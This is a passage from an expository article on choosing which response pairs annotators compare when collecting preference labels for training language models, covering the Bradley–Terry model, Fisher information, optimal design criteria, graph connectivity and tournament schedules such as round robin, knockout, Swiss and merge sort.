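# Designing comparison queries for efficient and safe preference elicitation

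## Preference comparisons and the model behind them

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Developers of AI language models do much of it with comparisons, in which a person, the annotator, sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses as a running example a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL's response was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response was Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, with a note that political positions can change and that a recent source was worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

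That preference is the label, and it contains very little information. It doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence, or how large the difference in quality seemed. Training therefore takes many thousands of labels, and someone has to decide which pairs to show, in what order, and to which annotators. A rule for making that decision is a design. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe common practice as mechanical, with developers generating a few responses to each prompt and paying for labels on one pair or on all of them. Since responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, they suggest generating more responses and labelling only the pairs worth the money. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, so a thousand such prompts give 45,000 pairs to choose from.

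### From labels to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate answers that people wrote. Comparisons come next, partly because people find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one. In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparison labels to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the predicted reward. They then adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model. Without it, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any that annotators saw, where the reward model's errors are easy to exploit.

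*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected a dataset of 40,476 preference samples. Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each sample on a six-point scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, dropped samples where even those three differed widely, and left ties out of reward-model training. Developers can train without such labels where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, but not for tasks such as writing an engaging story.

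### The Bradley–Terry model

To work back from labels to rewards, one needs an account of how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. As Newman (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, recounts, Zermelo published the formula in 1929 as a way to rate competitors by "playing strength", and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

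Fitting the model means finding the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. Let xᵢ be the prompt in comparison i, yᵢ⁺ the response that won and yᵢ⁻ the one that lost. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

and training a reward model amounts to adjusting the network's weights to make this sum as large as possible. A pair that the network orders correctly and with confidence adds almost nothing to the sum. A pair that it gets wrong by a gap of 4.6 subtracts about 4.6.

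Rewards appear in this sum only as differences between two responses to one prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged, because 102 − 101 equals 2 − 1 and the predicted chance stays at 73%. The constant can be different for each prompt, so any function f(x) of the prompt can be added to the reward, and no number of labels would reveal it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite.

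The ambiguity is harmless for training a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. But the ambiguity matters when the reward is read as a safety score. When both responses to a prompt are dangerous, the label records only which one the annotator preferred, and that response may get a higher reward than a harmless response to another prompt. Wang and colleagues let annotators answer that neither response was valid, but removed every sample on which anyone did so. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, allow comparisons between responses to different prompts. These would put the rewards on a common scale with only a single constant undetermined, but most preference data contain no such comparisons.

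The same cancellation opens a shorter route from labels to policy, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The policy π that best balances reward against the KL penalty satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model from which training starts, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a normalising constant. Z(x) is expensive to compute. However, it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of every difference. Developers can then put the log-ratio in place of the reward in the log-likelihood and train the policy on the labels directly, with no separate reward model.

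Even differences between scores may be impossible to estimate if the wins do not connect all the items. Newman notes that when each item has its own score, the likelihood has a maximum only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite estimated score. One remedy is to add two fictitious comparisons per item against an average opponent, one won and one lost.

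### How much one comparison teaches

Fisher information measures how far an answer narrows down an unknown quantity, here the reward gap Δ = r(A) − r(B). Write p for σ(Δ), and let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The log-likelihood of a single answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p), and with that slope the derivative with respect to Δ simplifies to y − p, the difference between the outcome and its predicted chance. Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since y behaves like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p,

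I(Δ) = p(1 − p)

An even match therefore provides 0.25 units of information, a 90-to-10 match 0.09, and a 99-to-1 match 0.0099. Information adds up over independent answers, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total. Reducing that error to 0.2 requires a total of 25, which takes 100 answers if the match is even, about 280 at 90 to 10, and about 2,500 at 99 to 1.

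A comparison gives the most information about Δ when its outcome is least predictable. A lopsided comparison has less noise, but its outcome also barely responds to changes in Δ. Raising Δ by 0.1 increases A's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points in an even match and by about 0.1 percentage points at 99 to 1. Information is the square of that sensitivity divided by the variance of the outcome, and the squared sensitivity falls faster than the variance as a match becomes more uneven. Shen and colleagues use the analogy of a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about how good either player is.

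This argument considers only a single gap. In a reward model with many parameters, p(1 − p) is multiplied by a term for how much the features of the two responses differ. A moderately uneven pair can therefore be more informative than an even one. Criteria such as D-optimality, which favours the set of pairs that most shrinks the joint confidence region, take both factors into account. These calculations don't account for the harm that a mistaken reward might do.

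### Fixed, batch and sequential designs

Looking for even matches is circular, because p depends on the rewards that the labels are supposed to reveal. Designs differ in how much earlier answers can guide later queries.

A fixed design is one the developer settles before any annotator starts. Han and colleagues define it as a probability distribution over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, from which the developer draws as many pairs as the budget allows. Many preference datasets are built in roughly this way, because annotation is expensive to coordinate and easier to organise around a finished list. The drawback is that the developer has to guess every p.

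A batch design proceeds in rounds. In Shen and colleagues' procedure, the developer fits a reward model to the labels collected so far, scores a pool of candidate pairs, sends the best-scoring set to annotators, and refits the model with their answers added. A fully sequential design repeats this after every answer. Liu and colleagues write the sequential rule as choosing the available query with the highest acquisition score, which might be the model's uncertainty about the reward gap or the expected information gain. Each query then draws on all the answers so far, but annotators have to wait while the model updates, and hundreds of them cannot easily work in parallel. Batches are a compromise between using the latest answers and letting annotators work in parallel. Both adaptive designs also complicate the statistics, because queries that depend on earlier answers violate the independence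 assumption behind standard error bars.

### Where the model can fail

Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model normally assume that all annotators share one reward, that they choose consistently, and that the noise in their choices depends only on the reward gap.

Pooled labels make the shared reward hard to check. If 60% of answers favour A, each person might pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always pick A and the rest always B. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, illustrates this with a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply about 88% for the third comparison. Yet a population of people with fixed but different tastes can reproduce all three observed figures. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*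 (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify such a mix of tastes, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. In a medical setting, the split might be between a doctor who notices a dangerous dose and an annotator who does not, and the fitted reward would treat their disagreement as noise.

Annotators may also answer inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no stable preference to report. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence includes ratings as well as choices, and they accept that people probably judge clear differences in quality reliably. But the rule of seeking even matches steers queries towards close calls, where answers may be less reliable. In the extreme case, if an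 annotator answers at random, every pair comes out at 50–50 and looks maximally informative, even though the answers carry no information.

Replacing human labelers with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several orderings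 often predicted such choices better than one ordering, though for some models and tasks the fitted mixture collapsed to a single ordering.

The assumption about noise fails when the comparison itself is difficult. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is much harder to compare with the second, because the buyer has to weigh a fixed fee against a variable one. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, found that people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeats of the problems with the sharpest trade-offs than on repeats of those with the mildest. Differences in taste between people cannot easily explain this, since the same person answered both times. But in pooled data from two other experiments, Si found that such differences explained the violations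 well without any appeal to difficulty. A result near 50–50 may thus come from nearly equal rewards, a divided population or a hard trade-off, and the argument for even matches applies only to the first.

### Three tests for a design

Statisticians usually judge a query design by how accurate the reward or policy becomes for a given number of labels. This measure assumes every label takes the same effort, so the burden on annotators should be measured separately. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators read an average of about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses per query before writing their justification. A design that needs fewer labels may still require more work if it selects long or closely matched pairs.

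The remaining test is accuracy on rare or dangerous outputs, where a good average can hide errors. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by clinicians, who also rated the responses for harmlessness and accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest Bradley–Terry score but received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last on preference. The models did not all face the same cases, so these rates are not a fair ranking of their safety. In the more informative comparison within pairs, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own safety ratings did.

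The tests can also conflict. Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe prompts and responses out of their dataset, which spares annotators from reading them. But no selection from the remaining pairs can train a reward model on how people would have judged the removed material.

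## Optimal designs for comparing a fixed set of items

Suppose a developer has ten responses to one prompt and enough money for a few hundred comparisons. The simplest model gives each response its own unknown reward and ignores the text. The developer must divide the comparisons among the 45 possible pairs. Statisticians studied this problem for chess tournaments, taste tests and consumer surveys long before language models existed. Many of their results are easiest to follow if one draws the design as a graph.

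### The information matrix as a graph

Draw each item as a point, and join two points with a line if annotators compare those items. The line between items i and j gets the weight

w_ij = n_ij · p_ij(1 − p_ij)

where n_ij is the number of times annotators compare the pair and p_ij is the chance that i beats j. This weight is the Fisher information that the pair's own answers contain about its reward gap.

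The information matrix for all the rewards has −w_ij as its entry for items i and j, and its diagonal entry for item i is the total weight of the lines that meet at i. This matrix is the Laplacian of the weighted graph, and Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, use this connection to compute good designs quickly. Every row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all rewards changes no prediction. Variances come from fixing one item's reward at zero, deleting its row and column, and inverting the remaining matrix.

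A shortcut for small graphs is to treat each line as a resistor with resistance 1/w_ij. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two items equals the effective resistance between their points. Resistances along a single route add up, and each additional route lowers the effective resistance.

Take four equally good responses, W, X, Y and Z, and a budget of 12 comparisons. Each comparison provides 0.25 units of information.

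If annotators compare all six pairs twice, every line has a weight of 0.5 and a resistance of 2. The direct route between W and X has a resistance of 2, and the routes through Y and Z each have a resistance of 4. These routes are in parallel, so their reciprocals add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The combined resistance is therefore 1, and so is the variance of the gap. The same holds for every other pair.

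If annotators compare only W with X, X with Y, and Y with Z, four times each, the graph is a path, and every line now has a resistance of 1. The variance of the estimated gap is 1 between neighbours, 2 between items two steps apart, and 3 between the two ends. If annotators instead compare W four times with each of the other items, the graph is a star, and the variance is 1 for gaps that involve W and 2 for the rest. The complete design estimates the gap between W and X as precisely as the path or the star does, with half as many direct comparisons of that pair, and it estimates the other gaps at least as precisely.

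### Criteria for choosing a design

A design that is better for some gaps may be worse for others, so statisticians reduce the information matrix to a single number. The D-criterion is the determinant of the matrix after one row and column are deleted. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region. By Kirchhoff's theorem, the determinant equals the sum, over all spanning trees, of the product of each tree's weights. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the items without forming a loop. The complete graph on four items has 16 spanning trees, each contributing 0.5³, so its determinant is 2. The path and the star each have one spanning tree, so their determinants are 1.

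The A-criterion is the average variance of the rewards. When the rewards are centred on zero, this is proportional to the average variance of the gaps between all pairs of rewards, which is easier to interpret. The G-criterion is the largest variance of any predicted gap. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, mostly use the E-criterion, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, λ₂, also known as the algebraic connectivity. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and λ₂ is above zero only if the graph is connected. The inverse of λ₂ is the variance of the combination of rewards that the data determine least precisely.

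| Design for 12 comparisons | D: determinant (higher is better) | A: average gap variance (lower is better) | G: largest gap variance (lower is better) | E: λ₂ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, twice each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Path, three pairs four times each | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Star, three pairs four times each | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The complete design is best under all four criteria, but the path and the star are equally good under the D-criterion. Röttger and colleagues define the D-efficiency of a design for m items as the ratio of its determinant to the best possible one, raised to the power 1/(m − 1). The path and the star each have a D-efficiency of 0.79, so they need about 26% more comparisons to match the complete design.

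A result known as the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows whether a design can still be improved. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, apply it to paired comparisons. With N comparisons in total, a design is D-optimal exactly when

N · p_ij(1 − p_ij) · (variance of the gap between i and j) ≤ m − 1

for every pair, including pairs that the design leaves out. In the complete design the left side is 12 × 0.25 × 1 = 3 for all six pairs, which equals m − 1. On the path it is 9 for the two ends, so moving some comparisons to that pair would improve the determinant. When all items are equally good, p(1 − p) is the same everywhere, and the D-optimal design is also G-optimal.

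These criteria treat all items alike. Suppose that Z might be dangerous and the developer mainly wants to know how it compares with the other three items. A star around Z gives the gaps between Z and the others a variance of 1, the same as the complete design. Comparing Z three times with each of the others, and the others once with each other, lowers this variance to 0.89. The gaps among the other three then have a variance of 1.33. To favor such a design, the developer has to use a criterion that gives more weight to the variances of the gaps involving Z.

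### When an estimate exists

If no comparison links one group of items to the rest, no number of answers will reveal how much better or worse that group is. Responses to different prompts usually have no such link. Using a reward model avoids this problem only under the assumption that the same features matter across prompts.

A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient for a finite estimate. Ford proved the exact condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it in terms of the graph of wins. For every split of the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. This is equivalent to Newman's condition that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. When one group wins every comparison against the rest, which statisticians call separation, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated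 gap between them grows, so no finite estimate maximizes it.

For example, if a terrible response loses every comparison, the labels show that it is worse than the others but put no upper limit on how much worse. Adding Newman's fictitious comparisons or penalizing large rewards makes the estimate finite, but the estimated gap then depends heavily on which remedy the developer chose and how strong it is. This matters if anyone uses the reward to judge how serious a failure is.

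*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing all the answers. Beforehand, a developer can choose a design that makes separation unlikely. In the example with 12 comparisons, the path and the star give an estimate only if both items in each of the three pairs win at least once. If the items are evenly matched, the four answers for a pair all agree with probability 1/8, so the chance that an estimate exists is (7/8)³, or 67%. For the complete design it is 88%. The variances above are therefore useful for comparing designs, but not as literal forecasts for 12 answers. With 1,200 answers they would be a hundredth as large, and separation would be very unlikely.

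*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a general guarantee for connected designs. If annotators compare each chosen pair at least L times, the estimate exists with probability of at least

1 − m(m − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L

where κ is the odds that the best item beats the worst. For four equally good items, eight comparisons per pair are enough for 95%. If the best and worst differ by 4.6 in reward, the formula requires about 550. This is pessimistic, since it demands an upset in every pair, but it shows how quickly wide gaps raise the cost. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* derives a condition for any graph that depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the information matrix. In a connected graph this is λ₂, so a high λ₂ helps with separation as well as with variance.

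### Why the best design depends on the rewards

Comparing all pairs equally often is optimal when all items are equally good, but not in general, because the weight of each line depends on p_ij. Röttger (2020), in *Geometry of Optimal Design*, gives the example of a tournament with a chess grandmaster, a professional, a regular player and a beginner. If the players' strengths differ enough, the organiser should schedule only games between neighbours in strength, so the games form a path.

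Suppose the developer has three items in a row and can make two comparisons to estimate the gap between the outer two. If all three are equally good, comparing the outer items directly twice gives a variance of 2, while comparing each outer item once with the middle one gives 4 + 4 = 8. If each item instead beats the next 90% of the time, the odds that the first beats the third are 81 to 1. Two direct comparisons then give a variance of about 41, and comparing each outer item with the middle one gives about 22.

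Kahle and colleagues prove a general version for saturated designs, which use only m − 1 pairs, the smallest number that can connect m items. Every saturated design that is D-optimal for some set of rewards is a path, with equally many comparisons of each pair. Of the 20 ways to choose three pairs among four items, 12 are paths, and each is optimal for some rewards. Four leave an item out, and the other four are stars, which are not D-optimal for any rewards. Comparing every response with one fixed baseline is a star, so another design is always better by this criterion.

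Their inequalities also show that, for evenly spaced items, a path becomes optimal once each item beats the next about 74% of the time. The optimal design changes gradually before that point. Along one line of increasingly unequal rewards for four items, Kahle and colleagues found that it first used all six pairs unequally, then five, four and finally three. In the limit of very wide gaps, the even design needed twice as many comparisons as the path. For m items the factor is m/2, because only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs are still informative.

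However, a path compares only as many pairs as there are unknown reward gaps, so the Bradley–Terry model fits any observed win rates and the data cannot be used to detect a misfit. In the snack experiment that Si analysed, the misfit was detectable only because participants also compared KitKat with Fruit Snacks directly. A design that is optimal under the model may therefore be a poor choice for someone who doubts it.

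### Choosing a design before the rewards are known

Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one set of rewards. The simplest approach is to guess the rewards, perhaps from an existing reward model, and use the design that is optimal for the guess. A Bayesian design maximises the average of the criterion over a probability distribution of rewards. A minimax design does as well as possible in the worst case that the developer considers plausible.

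Suppose the developer believes that four responses are either equally good or spaced, in a known order, so that each beats the next 90% of the time. The even design has a D-efficiency of 1 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, while the path has efficiencies of 0.79 and 1, respectively. A compromise that puts 87% of the comparisons on the three neighbouring pairs and spreads the rest over the other three pairs has an efficiency of about 0.9 in both cases, and it still includes some comparisons that can be used to test the model.

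Kahle and colleagues suggest working in two stages. A small screening experiment gives rough estimates of the rewards, and the developer then uses the design that is optimal for those estimates. Swiss and knockout tournaments go further by using each round's results to choose the next round's pairs. Because the screening experiment is noisy, a developer who drops pairs too early may drop the wrong ones.

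The possible gain from an optimal design depends mainly on how far apart the items are. In simulations with six items shown three at a time, Röttger and colleagues found that the even design had an average efficiency of 0.99 when the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.89 when it was 1, and 0.54 when it was 2. They also examined 633 cricket matches among 13 teams in the Indian Premier League. By the fitted strengths, the best team would beat the worst only about 80% of the time, and an even schedule would have had an efficiency of 0.99. The actual schedule had an efficiency of 0.78, so about 490 well-chosen matches would have been as informative. When items are this close, spreading the comparisons evenly is more important than knowing the strengths.

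### How error grows with the number of items

A poor choice of graph requires a modest number of extra comparisons with four items, but it can require far more with many items. When all m items are equally good, the average gap variance in a star is 2(m − 1)/m times that of the complete design with the same budget, and in a path it is (m + 1)/3 times. These factors are 1.8 and 3.7 for ten items, and about 2 and 34 for 100 items.

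Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for unequal rewards. They assume that all rewards lie within a known range, fix the design in advance, and bound the worst-case expected squared error, summed over all items. With n comparisons, no design can do better than a constant times m²/n. The complete graph and the star both achieve this rate. The worst-case error is at least of order m³/n for a path and for a barbell, in which annotators compare all pairs within each of two groups but only one pair across them.

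Their upper bound on the error is proportional to m/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is now the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph whose weights are the shares of comparisons that each pair receives. The barbell shows that a design can include many pairs and still be poor. It contains almost half of all possible pairs, but only one of them links its two groups, so any estimate of the difference between the groups depends on that pair.

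Expanders also achieve the m²/n rate, even though they are very sparse. In an expander, each item has only a few partners, but every large group of items is well connected to the rest. For 1,000 items, a complete graph has 499,500 pairs, while an expander with ten partners per item has 5,000. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders when the budget is small.

Shah and colleagues tested a path, a barbell, a two-dimensional grid, an expander and a complete graph on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 140 workers to the five graphs and estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. The complete graph generally had the lowest error and the path the highest. These tasks have correct answers, so the experiment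 supports the theory more directly for perceptual judgements than for preferences.

The finding that paths do badly is consistent with the theorem that a path can be optimal, because the two results assume different gaps between neighbouring items. Shah and colleagues keep the range of rewards fixed, so neighbours get closer together as the number of items grows. Kahle and colleagues' paths require wide gaps between neighbours. Ten responses from one model to the same prompt may well be closely matched, in which case a path would be a bad design. A pool that mixes good answers with severe failures has at least one wide gap, and few designs will measure that gap precisely.

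### Film ratings and a football schedule

Osting and colleagues applied the graph view to two existing datasets. They assume that each comparison measures the size of a difference, with equal noise for every pair. The information matrix is then the Laplacian of the plain comparison counts and doesn't depend on the rewards. For Bradley–Terry data, this matrix is accurate only when the items are about equally good.

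To improve a dataset, they add comparisons greedily. They compute the eigenvector for λ₂, which gives each item a number, and add a comparison between the two items whose numbers differ most. Then they recompute the eigenvector and repeat. In a graph with a bottleneck, items on opposite sides get very different numbers, so the procedure tends to add comparisons across the bottleneck.

The first dataset was Yahoo users' film ratings. Osting and colleagues treated two ratings by the same user as a comparison of two films, which gave 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films. Adding 832 comparisons chosen by the greedy procedure, or 0.01% of the total, raised λ₂ from 154 to 333, while adding 832 random ones left it unchanged to two decimal places. Most of the improvement came from linking two weakly connected parts of the graph. Nobody collected the extra ratings, so the gain is calculated rather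 than observed. It is also a gain in information about the worst-determined combination of scores, and information about the average film's score may have increased much less.

The second dataset was the 2011–12 schedule of the top division of American college football, with 1,430 games among 246 teams. Teams mostly play within their own conference, so few games link one conference to another. The schedule's λ₂ was 0.70. Random schedules with about as many games averaged 2.89, and the greedy procedure reached 6.63. Osting and colleagues conclude that more games between conferences would make the rankings more informative.

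They also conclude that the choice of criterion matters little, because the greedy schedule was best on the D- and A-criteria as well. But on the D-criterion, the real schedule scored slightly higher than the random ones, 2.363 against 2.358 on a logarithmic scale. The D-criterion combines all 245 non-zero eigenvalues, so one very weak connection between groups of teams barely affects it. A developer who cares about a particular gap, such as the one between safe and dangerous responses, could miss a serious weakness by looking only at the D-criterion.

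Osting and colleagues assigned strengths to 119 teams from the top tier of that division, simulated results for the real schedule, and then doubled the number of games. The error of the estimated strengths fell from 17.3 to 11.4 when the greedy procedure chose the added games and to 13.3 when they were random. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 35% to 27% with the greedy procedure and to 30% with random games. Better connections improved the ranking, but by less than one might expect from the change in λ₂.

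### Items built from attributes

So far each item has had a separate reward. In market research, items are often combinations of attributes, such as the price, size and location of a flat, and the aim is to learn how much each attribute matters. The matrix entries then depend only on the attributes that differ between the two items, because shared attributes cancel out. Designs for reward models apply the same principle to learned features instead of a short list of attributes.

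*Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) considers attributes with two possible values. To learn the separate effect of each attribute, researchers should use pairs that differ in every attribute shown. To learn two-way interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another, they should use pairs that differ in about half of the attributes. With four attributes, pairs that differ in all four provide an average information of 4 about each separate effect and 0 about each two-way interaction. Pairs that differ in two attributes provide 2 and 2.67, respectively.

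To see why the interaction disappears, suppose responses are either confident or hesitant, and either right or wrong. Confidence might be welcome in a right answer and harmful in a wrong one, which is a two-way interaction. If we code each attribute as +1 or −1, the interaction is the product of the two values. A confident wrong answer and a hesitant right answer both have a product of −1, so the interaction cancels when annotators compare them. Comparing a confident wrong answer with a hesitant wrong one does reveal the interaction, because their products are −1 and +1. A dataset that always pairs good answers with answers that are bad in every way could therefore fail to measure this kind of harm, however many labels it contains.

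Comparing many attributes at once is also tiring, and fatigue can make the answers less valid, so researchers often use partial profiles, which vary some of the attributes and leave out the rest. In *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (2019), Nyarko extends the results to attributes with more than two values. When each attribute has 20 values, the best pairs for estimating two-way interactions differ in all attributes but one. The full designs are usually too large to carry out. For example, ten two-valued attributes give 129,024 pairs that differ in exactly five attributes. Nyarko recommends such designs mainly as benchmarks for smaller ones.

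These results assume that the researcher plans the experiment as if all items were equally attractive. In practice, a pair that differs in every attribute may have an obvious winner, which makes it uninformative. If it has no obvious winner, the annotator has to weigh several advantages against several drawbacks. Shubatt and Yang found that people contradict themselves more often when trade-offs are sharp.

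## Tournament schedules as comparison designs

Sports organisers cannot schedule every possible match, just as developers with a small labelling budget cannot collect every possible comparison. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) reviews how organisers deal with this problem and distinguishes the round robin, the knockout and the Swiss system. Sorting algorithms from computer science can also serve as schedules. A developer can use any of these methods to rank 16 responses to one prompt, with an annotator's choice between two responses replacing each match.

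### Four ways to rank 16 items

In a round robin, annotators compare every pair once. For 16 items, this takes 120 comparisons, 15 for each item. Since all items face the same opponents, ranking them by number of wins gives the same order as fitting the Bradley–Terry model. An item that beats each of the others 80% of the time wins 12 comparisons on average, so one unlucky loss has little effect on its rank. The format gives a good estimate of the whole order, but it uses many comparisons on pairs with an obvious winner.

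In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out. Sixteen items form eight pairs, the winners form four, and so on to the final, for a total of 15 comparisons. This picks a winner with few comparisons, but not reliably. An item that beats every opponent 80% of the time gets through all four rounds with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The ranking below the winner is even less reliable. Even if the better item always wins, the second-best reaches the final only when the draw puts it in the opposite half from the best, which has probability 8/15. Organisers therefore often seed the draw, using past results to keep the strongest players apart in the early rounds.

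In a knockout, half the items are compared only once and lose. A terrible response can therefore have the same record as a good one that met the best response first. The results also can't give finite Bradley–Terry scores, because the winner never loses. In a double knockout, an item leaves only after its second loss. With 16 items, this takes 30 or 31 comparisons, and four items still leave after only two comparisons each.

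In the Swiss system, no item drops out. The first eight pairs may be random. In the second round, winners meet winners and losers meet losers, and in each later round the organiser pairs items that have the same number of wins and have not yet met. After four rounds, or 32 comparisons, one item has four wins, four have three, six have two, four have one, and one has none. Sauer, Cseh and Lenzner (2024), in *Improving ranking quality and fairness in Swiss-system chess tournaments*, note that 16 players need at least four rounds to ensure that a player who wins every match finishes alone at the top. Organisers usually break ties with the Buchholz score, which adds up the wins of an item's opponents and so favours items that faced strong ones.

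*The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites a finding that, if the better player always wins, three Swiss rounds with eight players or four rounds with 16 identify the first and last places exactly but not the middle ones. However, one player still has no losses and another has no wins at that point, so the scores are not yet finite.

Merge sort is a typical sorting schedule. Annotators compare the items in eight pairs, and the developer then merges the ordered pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and the eights into one list. Each merge repeatedly compares the best remaining items of two lists. The whole sort takes between 32 and 49 comparisons and gives the complete order if every answer is right. It saves comparisons by inferring some results. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody compares A with C. Any sort must still compare the items that end up next to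 each other, because no other answer could settle their order. Every sort therefore includes the path of neighbours that Kahle and colleagues found optimal for widely spaced rewards.

The weakness of sorting is that it treats each answer as final. An annotator can insert a new response into a ranked list of 15 with four comparisons, first against the middle item, then against the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the first answer is wrong, the response ends up in the wrong half regardless of the other three answers.

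| Schedule for 16 items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | What it estimates well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 120 | 15 | The whole order |
| Knockout | 15 | 1 for half the items, 4 for the finalists | The winner, if upsets are rare |
| Swiss system, four rounds | 32 | 4 | The top and the bottom |
| Merge sort | 32 to 49 | Uneven | The whole order, if answers are reliable |

### More comparisons for the worst items

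A developer looking for harmful responses usually cares more about the bottom of the ranking than about the winner. Preference is an imperfect measure of harm, since clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data often preferred responses from a model with many harmlessness failures. But where annotators recognise harm and vote against it, a schedule can assign more comparisons to the worst items.

The simplest change is to reverse the knockout so that the loser advances. With 16 responses and 15 comparisons, the worst response is compared four times, and the eight first-round winners leave after one comparison. The format keeps the knockout's other faults. If there are two harmful responses, they meet in the first round with probability 1/15, in which case one of them wins and leaves.

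A four-round Swiss schedule contains both an ordinary knockout and a reversed one, which share the first round and together use 22 of its 32 comparisons. The developer can then compare the five items that have at most one win with each other. At least one pair of them has already met, so this takes at most nine more comparisons, for a total of at most 41. With error-free answers, the two worst items will always be in this group, because the second-worst can beat only the worst. The third-worst might have two wins and be left out, so a developer who expects several failures or noisy answers should use a larger group.

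As in the barbell design, measuring the gap between bad and acceptable responses requires comparing some bad responses with acceptable ones, even though most of those comparisons will have predictable outcomes.

### Pairing by expected information

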